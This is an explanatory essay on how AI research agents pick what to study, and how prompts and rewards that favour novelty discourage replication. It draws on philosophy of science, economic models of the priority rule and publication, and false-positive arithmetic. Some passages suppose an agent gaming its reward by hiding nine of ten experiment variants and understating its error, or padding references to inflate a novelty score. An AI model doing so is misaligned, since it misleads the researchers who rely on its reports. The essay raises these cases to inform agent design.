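# What AI research agents should find interesting, and how rewards for novelty distort the choice

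## How scientists and AI agents choose what to study

An AI research agent is a software system that uses a language model to propose research ideas, run experiments or write up results with little human direction. Many of these agents work in machine learning, where an experiment is a program and needs no laboratory. An agent that decides what to try next needs a rule for deciding, which its designers have to supply. Human scientists have the same problem, and much of the relevant thinking comes from their debates about it, which began long before these agents existed.

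Suppose an agent has enough computing time for one project on training small language models. It could test an unusual hypothesis, such as that models learn grammar faster when the hardest sentences come first. It could try a known method with one more setting. Or it could repeat a published result that dozens of papers rely on and nobody has rerun. The unusual hypothesis would make the best title, and trying one more setting will almost certainly yield some small improvement. Repeating the published result may well only confirm it. That would be very useful to the people who rely on the result, but the agent would get little credit for it if graded on how new its paper is.

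Until recently, people chose what to study and machines carried out the work. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, searches a space far too large for any human to search, but people had decided that those shapes were worth knowing. In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, Khosrowi calls AlphaFold's task execution-level work and contrasts it with agenda-setting, which the builders of newer systems want to automate at least in part.

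### Novelty, risk and importance

Novelty is how much an idea or paper differs from earlier work, so the term means little without a stated way to measure that difference. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, list several measures in current use. One is the number of bits a model needs to encode the new item. Another is the item's distance from known items in a neural network's representation. A third identifies pairs of concepts that are unlinked in a knowledge graph, a map of which ideas go together in the literature. These measures can give different results, since two concepts that no paper has joined may still be close together in the network's representation.

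Risk here means uncertainty about whether a project will produce a usable answer before the budget runs out. Importance is how much that answer would change what other people believe or do.

Novelty, risk and importance do not always go together. For example, an agent could train a small model on text in which every "q" has been replaced with a "7", and measure how much worse the model gets. Probably nobody has done this, but the project can hardly fail and nobody needs the result. The agent could instead rerun, at full scale, the experiment that first supported a widely used training method. This project is not novel, but it is risky, because the original code may be missing and the computing time may run out halfway. It is also important, because the answer matters to everyone who uses the method. An agent told to find something new will prefer the first project.

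A finding can be interesting and still be wrong. *Scientific Utopia* (Nosek, Spies and Motyl, 2012) describes a study in which two psychologists, Motyl and Nosek, showed words in various shades of grey to 1,979 people from the political left, right and centre, and asked them to pick out the matching shade on a gradient. Moderates did better than extremists (p = .01, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear in about one in a hundred such studies if politics made no difference). This suggested that extremists literally saw the world in black and white. Before writing up the result, the pair repeated the study with 1,300 new participants, partly because collecting data online cost almost nothing and partly because they had not fixed their analysis in advance. The effect did not reappear (p = .59).

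The *prior probability* of a hypothesis is the chance that it is true before anyone tests it. A sceptic would have given a low prior probability to a link between voting and greyscale vision. *Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects a real effect. The second study had a power of .995, so it would have missed an effect as large as the original one about once in 200 tries, though it could have missed a much smaller effect more often. A *false positive* is a result that appears to support a false hypothesis. At the usual threshold of p = .05, about one in twenty tests of a false hypothesis produces a false positive, and the rate is higher if the researcher can choose among several analyses after seeing the data. *Replicability* is whether a new, independent test of the same claim gives the same result. The grey-shades effect did not replicate, though Nosek and colleagues add that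 this does not prove the original effect false.

At a given significance threshold and statistical power, the lower the prior probability of the hypotheses people test, the larger the share of their positive results that will be false. Novel work isn't unreliable by definition, though, because a novel experiment can test a hypothesis that is likely to be true. The experiment with the sevens is highly novel, for example, but its hypothesis that the model gets slightly worse is almost certainly true.

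### Worth pursuing, or likely to be true

Philosophers of science call an idea *pursuitworthy* if it deserves work before anyone knows whether it is true. The notion goes back to Larry Laudan, who in the 1970s distinguished whether the evidence for a theory is good enough to accept it from whether the theory is promising enough to work on.

Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, uses stomach ulcers to illustrate the gap between having evidence for a theory and having reason to pursue it. In 1980 doctors agreed that excess acid caused ulcers. Treatments based on the acid theory worked reasonably well, and a well-known 1954 study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren still pursued the theory that bacteria cause many ulcers, and eventually won a Nobel prize for it. The 1954 study was misleading, but it was real evidence, and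 the evidence overall was against their theory when they started. Fleisher argues that they were still right to start by the standards of good inquiry, apart from any hope of fame.

Fleisher argues that some features of a theory are reasons to work on it without being much evidence for it. Testability is the clearest example. He writes, "Most theories that are testable are false", so being testable hardly makes a theory more likely to be true. But a test moves inquiry forward even when the theory fails it. Similarly, a useful analogy with a better-understood subject can be a reason to work on a theory, because it suggests new predictions to check.

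Fleisher needs only one case, such as the ulcer research, in which it was reasonable to pursue a theory but not to believe it. The ulcer case is weak support for betting against consensus, because it was chosen in hindsight for its success, and nobody has counted the researchers who defied similarly strong evidence and got nowhere.

Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, follow a proposal by the nineteenth-century American philosopher Charles Peirce and treat the comparison of projects as a kind of economics. A project's expected gain is the sum of *p* × *v* over all its possible outcomes, where *p* is an outcome's probability and *v* its value. The researcher weighs that gain against the project's cost.

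Some invented numbers illustrate the choice at the start, assuming equal costs for all three projects. The unusual hypothesis has a 5% chance of being right, worth 100, and otherwise yields a null result (a test that finds no effect) worth 2, so its expected gain is 6.9. The extension has a 95% chance of an improvement worth 3, for an expected gain of about 2.9. The published result has an 80% chance of holding up, worth 4, and a 20% chance of collapsing, worth 20 because so many people depend on it. Repeating it therefore has the highest expected gain, 7.2. But if the unusual hypothesis had a 6% chance of being right, its expected gain would be 7.9, the highest of the three. Nobody can estimate such chances to within a percentage point. Duerr and Fischer accept this, and think the weighing is usually a matter of informed judgement that no formula will replace.

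The arithmetic is still useful because it separates risk, which affects the probabilities, from importance, which affects the values. Novelty has no separate term and matters only to the extent that new questions are more likely to have valuable answers that nobody has yet. The arithmetic also helps identify projects that are valuable whatever the result. Duerr and Fischer mention the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists expected to learn a great deal whether they found the particle or ruled it out. A high-powered replication of a widely used result is somewhat similar.

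### How an agent gets from reading to a paper

AI research agents usually read the literature, propose ideas, select among them, test them and write up the results. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the best-known examples, the AI Scientist. A person names a subfield of machine learning, and the system builds an archive of ideas, each with a title, a hypothesis and a plan of experiments. The version that starts from human-written code also scores each idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The system searches a database of papers, discards any ideas that are too close to existing work, and then runs the experiments. The more open-ended version explores many variants in a branching search, in which a language model picks the branches to continue based on performance figures, training behaviour and the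 quality of the plots. Finally, the system writes a paper, and an automated reviewer grades it.

An *interestingness measure* is any score, instruction or learned preference that an agent uses to decide what to study next. In the AI Scientist, the most visible example is the scores the system gives its own ideas when selecting among them. Before that, the wording of the prompt shapes which ideas the model proposes. The system makes a related judgement during testing, whenever it decides which branch should get more computing time. The AI Scientist repeats its own experiments with different random seeds (the arbitrary numbers that start a training run) to see how much its results vary, but the similarity filter would probably reject a proposal to repeat somebody else's experiment.

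In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) left more of the choice to the agent and recorded how it chose. The agent labels the first three questions it generates as obvious and caps their score for non-obviousness at 2 out of 5. It then writes at least twelve more and scores every candidate on seven scales: impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality, unpredictability, feasibility and strength of verification. Only the first five count towards the total that decides the winner, but a question must also meet a minimum level of feasibility. In one run the agent dropped its second-highest-scoring question, about whether sound-separation software preserves faint bird calls, because it could not get the software's model weights.

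Verifiability is also mostly a minimum requirement. An earlier check makes the agent revise or discard any question that relies on AI judgements with no public data to check them against. Once a question passes, it gains nothing from being easier to verify. Fujimura also tells the agent to avoid some types of study, including "quantitative re-confirmation of a known concern".

The person who writes an agent's instructions has more control over what it studies than the word "autonomous" suggests. When the instructions named computer science as the field, Fujimura's agents studied topics such as caches and document retrieval. After Fujimura removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems and open data, 14 of the next 15 candidate questions were about societal problems. Other parts of the instructions changed at the same time, so Fujimura presents this as an observation,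 not a controlled comparison. Still, it is hard to attribute such a large shift to the other edits.

What should an interestingness measure try to capture? Krenn and Champion report that psychologists usually combine two ingredients. The thing must be new and complex, and the person must feel able to understand it. Krenn has collected more than four thousand ratings of AI-generated ideas from senior scientists, and he and Champion write that they still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting. Designers therefore fall back on quantities that a computer can work out, and surprise is a popular one. It comes in two versions:

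- *Shannon's surprisal* is −log *P*(data). It is high when the agent's current model gave the data a low probability.
- *Bayesian surprise* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the agent's beliefs after the data to its beliefs before, that is, the sum over hypotheses *h* of *P*(*h* | data) × log[*P*(*h* | data) / *P*(*h*)]. It is zero when the data leave every belief where it was.

A page of random digits has very high surprisal but should not change anyone's beliefs, so it matters a good deal whether an agent that looks for surprises measures them by surprisal or by how much they change beliefs.

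The other common approach is to learn the measure from people, by training a model to predict what scientists will work on next or which ideas they will rate highly. Khosrowi objects that such predictions reflect everything that drives scientists' choices, including fashion, funding and who knows whom. He argues that a topic is not worth researching just because scientists are likely to study it, or just because it would otherwise go unstudied. Someone has to supply a standard of worth from outside the data, and he finds that the builders of these systems have not said what it would be.

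### What designers tell agents to look for

Most designers write novelty into the prompt as the standard for choosing ideas. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, reproduce instructions from five set-ups for generating ideas. The AI Scientist's prompt allows any ideas or experiments but adds "make sure they are novel". In Agent Laboratory, one model plays a postdoc who advises another playing a PhD student, and the postdoc's instructions include "Your idea should be very innovative and unlike anything seen before." Tang and Yang's version of Co-Scientist, a Google system that makes hypotheses compete in a tournament, includes an instruction to "rank hypotheses by novelty, significance, feasibility, and testability". They rebuilt the system from its published description, so the wording may not be Google's.

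Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Tang and Yang also list "Make sure your new output is very different" among Agent Laboratory's novelty instructions. In the full prompt, that sentence immediately follows a reminder of the agent's previous command, so it seems intended more to stop the agent from repeating itself than to demand original science. Designers also seldom ask only for novelty. The prompts for ResearchAgent, another of the five, call for a problem that is "original, clear, feasible, relevant, and significant". They mention reproducibility only at the last stage, when the agent designs an experiment for a problem and method it has already chosen. Neither ResearchAgent's prompts nor the AI Scientist's prompts for generating ideas tell the agent to consider whether the results in the papers it starts from are correct.

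Asking agents for novel ideas also doesn't guarantee them. Tang and Yang found that the agents' ideas resembled each other more than human papers from the same research areas did.

### Two complaints about human science

The designers' push for novelty is reasonable, because many people think human science has too little of it. Slides from the director of NIH, the US government's medical research agency, list "Too much safe, incremental science" as one of the problems (NIH, 2026). The proposed remedy is to stop funding projects strictly by a cut-off in reviewers' scores, so that the agency's institutes have more room for high-risk, high-reward research.

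The same slides list "Research doesn't replicate" as another problem and a programme of replication as the remedy. In an earlier NIH account of his plans, the director promised a journal for replication studies and rewards for scientists who take part in replication efforts. He also said that it was time to "swing for the fences with bold ideas".

Nosek and colleagues argue that science rewards new results over replication. Scientists need publications to get jobs, promotion and grants, and journals prefer results that are new and positive. This encourages scientists to chase new ideas instead of collecting more evidence on old ones, to leave null results unpublished, and to run several analyses and report only the favourable ones (selective reporting). They can do this without being dishonest, because most of these practices are reasonable some of the time, and a researcher who wants a result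 will easily believe that this is one of those times. Nosek and colleagues cite a 1990 survey in which 94% of journal editors agreed that their policies did not list replications among the work they encouraged. They argue that dismissing replications "incentivizes novelty over truth", and that people who respond to one with "we already knew that" should instead say "someone has already claimed that".

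The complaints that science is too timid and that it overvalues novelty are easier to reconcile if we separate risk from novelty, and funding from publishing. Grant panels judge plans whose outcomes are unknown, while journal editors judge finished results and can hold out for surprising ones. A scientist who has to please both might choose projects that are nearly sure to produce something publishable, then report whichever analysis gave the most striking result. The projects would then be cautious and the surprising results unreliable. This is a guess about how people respond to incentives, but funders do treat novelty and risk differently.

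An instruction to be "unlike anything seen before" is meant to address the complaint that science is too timid. It does not address false results, and the AI Scientist's similarity filter may make that problem worse. The filter treats a published claim as known, so a plan to test it again does not count as an idea. Nosek and colleagues object to the same inference when journal editors make it.

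## Models of exploration and error in science

Science has long rewarded novelty through the *priority rule*, which gives credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and little or nothing to anyone who gets there second, however close the race was. Philosophers and economists have built simple mathematical models of how such rewards affect research. The models leave out most of what makes research hard, but they show which assumptions a case for novelty depends on, and some of those assumptions fail for AI research agents.

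### Why a prize for being first can help

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs and rule out structures one by one, or they can build toy models and guess. Everybody agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so every chemist uses X-rays. They still haven't found the structure, because only the toy models could have revealed it.

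An example with invented numbers shows how much a community can lose this way. Kitcher gives the chance that *n* people using a method will find the answer as *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the chance with unlimited people and *k* measures how quickly extra people make a difference. Suppose there are ten chemists and *k* is 0.5, with *p* at 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for toy models. Kitcher assumes that at most one method will deliver the answer, so the group's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances. If all ten chemists use X-rays, it is 60%. The best split is six on X-rays and four on models, which raises it to 83% because the last four chemists were adding almost nothing to the X-ray work.

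Now suppose that the chemists care only about winning a prize for finding the structure, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. When all ten use X-rays, each has a 6% chance of the prize. A chemist who leaves to build toy models alone has a 12% chance, so somebody leaves, and others follow. They stop switching when seven are using X-rays and three are building toy models, because anyone who switched after that would lower their own chance. Although nobody was trying to help the group, its chance of success is then 81.5%, which is almost the best possible.

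Kitcher makes a similar argument about rival theories. Suppose that one theory has a 55% chance of being true and its only rival has 45%. If everyone works on the more likely theory, the community gains *u*₁ if it is true and loses the same amount if it is false, for an expected gain of 0.1 × *u*₁. If the community splits, it settles the question with probability *p*, the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems when enough people work on it. The gain, *u*₂, is smaller because half the effort went into the wrong theory. If *p* is 0.8 and *u*₂ is half of *u*₁, splitting has an expected gain of 0.4 × *u*₁. Splitting has the higher expected gain until the more likely theory has a 70% chance of being true.

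Kitcher argues that a scientist who only wants true beliefs for herself has no reason to spend years on a theory that is probably false. If everyone believes the likelier theory, anyone who works on the other one needs some other motive, such as ambition, stubbornness or loyalty to their country's scientists. Kitcher mentions the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when apparently rigorous calculations ruled it out.

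The prize does not always work, because some methods produce very little until enough people are using them. A lone chemist who switches to one gains nothing, so a large community can stay stuck on the favoured method. Kitcher suggests that heads of laboratories can solve this problem, since they can move a whole group at once.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, extends the idea to explain why science has the priority rule. He treats any scheme of scientific rewards as a way of dividing resources among research programmes so that society benefits most. He argues that the priority rule does this especially well when a second success adds little to the first.

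Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg argue that slightly weakening two key assumptions makes the models behave in qualitatively different ways, according to a summary of their project, *Division of Cognitive Labor*. They conclude that the models are not robust enough to show that the priority rule ensures the best division of labour. In Kitcher's model, chemists know each method's chances of success and how many colleagues are using it. Kitcher defends this as an idealisation of real scientists' rough sense of which approaches are crowded. The models are therefore good evidence that a prize can spread scientists across methods, but weak evidence of how well it does so in practice.

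### Nobody checks the winner

These models leave out replication, which is a more serious problem for AI research. Kitcher assumes that any answer is "recognizably either correct or incorrect". In the version about theories, he assumes that a theory which overcomes all its problems is true, so there is "no need to worry about false positives". He even allows that "vices from greed to fraud" might play a constructive role, which is plausible only if fraudulent answers are easy to spot.

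Romero (2017) argues in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that the case for the priority rule depends on strong, unstated assumptions about how well findings replicate. He uses evidence about real research to question those assumptions, and concludes that the rule systematically discourages replication.

The molecule example shows why. Suppose the chemists can announce structures that may be wrong, and have a third option of checking someone else's announcement. A chemist who uses X-rays or builds toy models has about an 8% chance of winning the prize. A chemist who checks has no chance, because the prize goes to whoever announced the structure first. So nobody checks, even if the answer matters enormously to everyone else.

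Romero's objection also affects Strevens's explanation. A second success adds little when everybody can see that the first is genuine, but if the announced structure is as likely to be wrong as right, a successful check could easily be worth more than the announcement. The priority rule may still be a good way to spread people over different approaches, but checking needs a separate reward. An AI research agent scored on how different its paper is from earlier work needs that reward too, because it has the same incentives as the chemists and usually no colleague with a different job.

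### How far from existing knowledge to go

The priority rule rewards new answers but doesn't specify how new the question should be. Carnehl and Schneider (2025) built an economic model to work that out in *A Quest for Knowledge*. They place all possible questions on a line, where neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. For example, each point could be a size of language model, and the question could be which learning rate works best at that size. The learning rate controls how much a model changes at each training step. Someone who knows the best rate for one size can guess well for a slightly larger model but only poorly for a much larger one.

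In the model, the answers follow a Brownian path, a curve that wanders at random along the line. This makes it easy to calculate how uncertain a guess is:

- Beyond the last known answer, the variance of a guess equals the distance *d* from that answer.
- Between two known answers a distance *X* apart, the variance is *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*, which is smaller because there is information on both sides.
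- People act on a guess only if its variance is below a limit *q*, and they then gain 1 − variance/*q*.

The value of knowledge is the sum of these gains over all questions. A discovery is therefore valuable mainly because it improves guesses about neighbouring questions.

For a question at a distance *d* of up to 4*q* from the last known answer, the value of a discovery is *d* − *d*²/(6*q*). The first term counts the questions that now lie between two known answers. The second is subtracted because guesses about those questions get vaguer as the stretch gets longer. The value is highest at a distance of 3*q*, where it is 1.5*q*. It is only 0.83*q* at a distance of *q*, where the discovery adds little to what people could already guess, and 1.15*q* at 6*q*, where people still can't say much about the questions in between. A question can therefore be too novel as well as not novel enough,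 but an instruction to be "unlike anything seen before" sets no upper limit on novelty.

Carnehl and Schneider show that answering the best-placed question in a gap between known answers is worth more than any step beyond the frontier once the gap is longer than about 4.3*q*. The best place is the middle in gaps of up to 6*q*, but nearer to one end in gaps longer than 8*q*. The most valuable gap to fill is about 6.2*q* long. In some gaps, a researcher who picks the more novel question is also more likely to succeed. A question further from the nearest known answer is closer to the one on the other side, and it may be valuable enough that the researcher works much harder on it.

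Carnehl and Schneider call a question a *moonshot* if it is more than 3*q* beyond the frontier. Suppose that research costs nothing and always succeeds. Two steps of 3*q* produce known answers at 3*q* and 6*q*. A moonshot to 6*q*, followed by the question at 3*q*, produces the same knowledge. But people have knowledge worth 1.5*q* after the first 3*q* step and only 1.15*q* after the moonshot, so the moonshot is the worse route. Gans (2026), in *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge*, confirms in a simpler two-period version that when research is costless, an ideal planner never goes far out and then returns to fill the new gap.

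The case for moonshots depends on research being costly and uncertain. Researchers who bear those costs take steps shorter than 3*q*, and sometimes fail. A moonshot makes the next researcher's search less costly and more likely to succeed, because the variance of a guess at the middle of a 6*q* gap is 1.5*q*, half what it would be 3*q* beyond the frontier. This benefit goes to later researchers, so a researcher credited only for a discovery's immediate value will ignore it.

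In an earlier version of the paper, Carnehl and Schneider compare a 6*q* moonshot with a 3*q* step for someone who values each period at 90% of the one before. The moonshot is better when the cost parameter is between about 0.01 and 2.13. The best distance is between 5*q* and 6*q* when that parameter is 1, and between 8*q* and 9*q* when it is 0.1. If research is very expensive, later researchers will probably fail to fill the gap, so the moonshot isn't worth it. These comparisons favor moonshots because they assume that the first one succeeds and costs nothing. In the final version, though, Carnehl and Schneider report that their main conclusion still holds in numerical checks that count the costs.

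So a distant question is worth pursuing if somebody fills the gap afterwards. When chances to direct research are rare and research is otherwise going well, finishing a partly filled gap is better in the model than starting another moonshot. A set of agents that each look for the most distant question would leave the gaps unfilled. Changing who gets credit can shift this balance, but may shift it too far. In Gans's version, giving credit mainly for unique contributions encourages expansion, while generous credit for shared contributions leads to too much filling in.

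All of this assumes that every answer researchers find is correct. If the moonshot's answer is wrong, it will mislead everyone who uses it to guess the answers to the questions in between, and the more of these questions there are, the greater the damage.

### How many positive results are true

A short calculation shows how often a positive result will be right. Suppose that researchers test 1,000 hypotheses with a prior probability of 0.05, so that 50 are true. With a statistical power of 0.8, they detect 40 of those. The other 950 are false, and at a false-positive rate of 0.05, 47.5 of them produce positive results anyway. Only 40 of the 87.5 positive results, or 46%, are true. In general:

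share of positive results that are true = prior × power / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate)

If the prior is 0.5, the same tests give 400 true positives and 25 false ones, so 94% of the positives are true, even though the experiments are no better. Ulrich and Miller (2020), in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, reach a similar conclusion from a more general analysis. They find that how often results replicate depends mainly on the proportion of tested effects that are real. They also think that discussions of replication blame bad research practices too much.

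Bad practices can matter much more when experiments are easy to run. Suppose an agent tests each unlikely hypothesis with ten independent variants of an experiment and reports a success if any of them works. A true hypothesis will almost certainly produce at least one success, but a false one will also do so with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

| Hypotheses tested (1,000 in each case) | True positives | False positives | Share true |
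|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 0.5, one test each | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| Prior 0.05, one test each | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| Prior 0.05, ten variants each, any success reported | 50 | 381 | 12% |

Even two hidden attempts reduce the share from 46% to about 34%. Ten attempts would be a lot for a human laboratory, but an agent may try ten variants in an afternoon without anyone intending to mislead. The variants will often use the same data, so they are not fully independent, which makes the problem somewhat less severe.

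The ten variants are a problem only because the agent hides nine of them, so the remedy is to report every attempt. On average, a true hypothesis would succeed in eight of the ten variants and a false one in 0.5. Readers can usually tell the two apart easily from all ten results, but not from the best one alone.

Long shots can still be worth pursuing under this formula. A 46% chance of being right is a big improvement on 5% and may justify a closer look, but it doesn't justify building on the result as if it were true.

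### Checking the interesting results afterwards

Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020), in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, argue that replicating every result before publishing it is a wasteful way to deal with unreliable results. They simulate a community that starts with 100 experiments, in a world where 9% of the possible effects are real. In one version, researchers replicate every positive result themselves and publish only those that replicate successfully. In the other, they publish every positive result immediately, and the community replicates only those it finds interesting.

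Researchers discover the same number of true and interesting effects in both versions, but replicating before publication takes about ten more experiments. When a good theory guides the search, more of the initial results are positive, so replicating all the positive results takes up to 40% more experiments. The increase reaches 50% or more if researchers also replicate well-supported null results.

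Waiting to replicate findings until they attract interest takes less work because the community ignores most findings and gains nothing from knowing whether those replicate. Lewandowsky and Oberauer base their measure of interest on citations to psychology articles, nearly 40% of which received five or fewer citations within three years. They acknowledge that the advantage of waiting follows almost automatically from uneven interest. Any unevenness produces it, and it disappears only if everyone finds all results equally interesting.

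The simulation also treats interest as unrelated to truth. The paper cites expert opinion and replication data for this assumption, but if surprising findings attract more attention and replicate less often, the community's attention will go disproportionately to false results until somebody checks them. Checking only the findings that attract attention would still take less work than checking everything.

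Their proposal depends on somebody carrying out the replications and on people changing their minds when one fails, both of which current science does poorly. Lewandowsky and Oberauer cite evidence that failed replications do little to reduce how often the original is cited, and that people still believe results from retracted papers. They therefore suggest publishing new findings provisionally, with a ban on citing them or reporting them in the media for perhaps a year. Anyone who replicated a finding would become a co-author, and if a replication failed, the finding would be withdrawn.

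The first round of tests on the 1,000 long shots produced 40 true positives and 47.5 false ones. If researchers retest only those 87.5 results, at a power of 0.9 and the usual false-positive rate of 0.05, 36 true results and 2.4 false ones remain positive. The share that is true rises from 46% to 94%, for less than 9% more experiments. A single round of tests on hypotheses with an even chance of being true would be equally reliable. On these numbers, it makes sense to explore unlikely ideas and then retest the few that appear to work.

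But the calculation assumes that the retest's errors are independent of the original test's. If 30% of the false positives come from a flaw that both tests share, those 14.25 results will pass again. For example, some of the test questions may have leaked into the model's training data, so that it scores well by reproducing memorized answers. Of the other 33.25 false positives, about 1.7 pass by chance. That leaves about 16 false results alongside the 36 true ones, so 31% of the results that pass both tests are false.

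| Share of false positives caused by a flaw the retest shares | True results that survive | False results that survive | Share of survivors that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 2.4 | 6% |
| 10% | 36 | 6.9 | 16% |
| 30% | 36 | 15.9 | 31% |
| 60% | 36 | 29.5 | 45% |
| All | 36 | 47.5 | 57% |

A retest that shares every flaw raises the share of false results from 54% to 57%, because it removes a few true results by chance and no false ones. Repeating a retest that shares some of the flaws helps little. In the 30% case, a second retest of the same kind would leave 32.4 true results and 14.3 false ones, so 31% would still be false. A second retest that shares none of the flaws would leave only 0.8 false results, or about 2% of those remaining.

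### Why publish surprising results at all

Frankel and Kasy (2022), in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, give the strongest argument against favouring unsurprising results, which these numbers might seem to support. They assume that research is useful because it helps people make decisions, and that each publication has a downside, such as drawing attention away from other studies. A result that doesn't change what anyone does has that downside and no immediate benefit. Journals should therefore publish results that change people's beliefs enough to change their decisions.

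A striking result may not be worth publishing if it is noisy, because it should change readers' expectations only slightly. Suppose readers expect a training method to improve accuracy by 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2, and a new study estimates the improvement at 8. If the study's standard error is also 2, readers should weight their earlier expectation and the new estimate equally, and expect an improvement of 5. If the standard error is 6, the estimate gets only a tenth of the weight, and they should expect 2.6. In one of Frankel and Kasy's main cases, the value of publishing equals the square of the change in expectation, which is 9 for the precise study and 0.36 for the noisy one.

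Frankel and Kasy use a standard related to Bayesian surprise, but they count a change in belief only if it improves somebody's decision. An agent judged by this standard could not score well by settling questions that nobody cares about.

Frankel and Kasy also warn that if a study's chance of publication depends on its estimate, the usual statistical methods give misleading answers when readers apply them to published studies. For example, published estimates will no longer be right on average. Journals can avoid this only by ignoring the finding when they decide whether to publish a study, although they can still prefer more precise studies. They think that moving toward this policy would make the published record more trustworthy but less useful for decisions.

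The case for publishing null results is stronger in a two-period version of the model. A precise null result today can stop people from overreacting to a noisy study tomorrow, so it may be worth publishing even if it changes nothing now. Kasy (2021) adds that journals have a reason to favour unsurprising findings if they are unsure about the quality of studies and mainly want to avoid publishing incorrect results.

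Frankel and Kasy's argument is about what to do with a finished result. They explicitly do not model the incentives of researchers or journals, so it is risky to turn their rule into a reward for an AI research agent. Readers in their model know how precise each study is and adjust their beliefs accordingly. An agent rewarded for changing beliefs could run ten variants, report the most surprising, and state a standard error that ignores the other nine. Readers would then change their beliefs far too much, and the agent would be rewarded for misleading them. Surprise is a good reason to publish an honestly measured result and check it soon, but a poor basis for rewarding an agent.

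### One developer, many copies

These models describe communities of people who compete and decide separately. A developer who runs many copies of one language model has an easier time with some of the problems and a harder time with others.

Dividing up the work should be easier with AI agents. Kitcher imagines a "philosopher-monarch" who can tell every scientist what to work on, and a developer has roughly that power over its agents. It can assign six copies to X-rays and four to toy models without offering anyone a prize, move a large group at once when a method needs many workers, and tell some copies to check results. The priority rule helps divide work among scientists when nobody can assign it, so a developer has little reason to recreate the rule by grading every copy on novelty.

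But Kitcher's monarch also has "an unerring eye" for the merits of theories, which a developer lacks. If the developer relies on the model to judge which approaches are promising, every copy is likely to make the same mistake. In a human community, a few people like du Toit will disagree with the majority, and some of them will be right. A developer who wants that kind of disagreement has to arrange it, for instance by reserving some computing time for approaches the model rates poorly.

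Copies may also add less than extra people would. In Kitcher's formula, each additional chemist improves a method's chances at least a little. In the extreme case, all copies using a method would make exactly the same attempts, so any number of them would achieve only as much as one. The best split of ten copies would then have a 35% chance of finding the molecule's structure, instead of 83%. Real copies vary more because language models choose their words partly at random, but they can still do much less independent work than their number suggests.

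Carnehl and Schneider's model has a similar feature. Its researchers are identical and see only past successes, so if one fails, the next makes the same choice and fails too, and progress stops. In the earlier version, Carnehl and Schneider defend this by saying that people with the same knowledge can be expected to reach correlated conclusions. They think progress would resume only after an outside change, such as the arrival of a different type of researcher. Their researchers cannot share failures because they cannot prove that they searched. A developer has complete logs, so it can tell later copies what has already failed. That should stop them from repeating the attempt, but it won't necessarily give them a better idea.

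Experiments that need little human time also weaken the case for replicating results only after publication. Lewandowsky and Oberauer estimated that publishing before replicating creates 188 extra hours of work for reviewers and editors (16 hours for each of 11.75 papers), and thought that the ten or so replications saved would take longer. By their figures, publishing first saves effort only if a replication takes more than about 19 hours of somebody's time. An agent can often rerun a small machine learning experiment with almost no human time, while people still have to read the papers. For such experiments, replicating every positive result before asking anyone to read about it would take less human time.

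A rerun by another copy of the same model may not be much of a check. Lewandowsky and Oberauer surveyed 102 people at a symposium on replicability, and 87% thought a replication was more informative if a different laboratory carried it out. None preferred one by the original authors. A second copy, using the same code and data, is closer to the original authors than to a different laboratory. It can catch a result that was due to luck, but it will probably miss a mistake the model tends to make. The same concern applies when copies of a model assess the safety of AI systems.

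A developer should therefore accept a weaker test if it is more independent. A retest with new data, new code and a different model might have a power of only 0.6. Applied to the 87.5 positive results from the long shots, it would keep 24 true results and 2.4 false ones, so 9% of the results it kept would be false. The more powerful retest that shared 30% of the false positives kept 36 true results, but 31% of the results it kept were false. The weaker test loses a third of those true discoveries, which is a real drawback if the aim is to find promising leads, but it is the better choice if other agents will build on the results.

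## Publication and funding records: what novel work earns

A prize for being first can draw scientists to neglected methods only if the rewards for novel work make up for its failures. Databases of papers and grants contain a good deal of evidence on what novel work earns in citations, prizes and renewed funding. Researchers have also used these databases to build measures of novelty, which a designer could easily turn into a measure of interestingness for an AI research agent.

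### Three ways to count novelty

Most of these measures treat a new idea as an unusual combination of old ones, and use a paper's reference list to see what it combined. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013) looked at every pair of references in 17.9 million papers and noted which two journals they came from. It then shuffled the citations, keeping the number to and from each paper the same, to see how often each pair of journals would occur by chance. The difference gives each pair a z-score, which is positive if the pair occurs more often than chance and negative if it occurs less often. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z-score of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

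Uzzi et al. describe each paper by two numbers. The median z-score of its pairs measures how conventional most of the paper is, and the tenth-percentile z-score measures how unusual its oddest pairs are. A paper has an unusual "tail" if its tenth percentile is below zero. About 41% of papers from the 1990s had an unusual tail, but fewer than 3% had a median below zero.

An agent could raise this score without doing more novel research. A paper with 20 references has 190 pairs of references. If two of the references come from an unrelated field, 36 of those pairs (19%) are cross-field, which can be enough to give the paper an unusual tail.

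Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) score a paper's novelty using only pairs of journals that no earlier paper has cited together. According to *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues, 2019), each new pair adds 1 − cos to the score, where cos is close to 1 if papers usually cite the two journals alongside the same other journals. A new pair of similar journals therefore adds little. A pair counts only if another paper cites the same two journals together within the next three years, so nobody can calculate the score when a paper comes out. Because the score leaves out new combinations that nobody reuses, it also measures success to a small degree.

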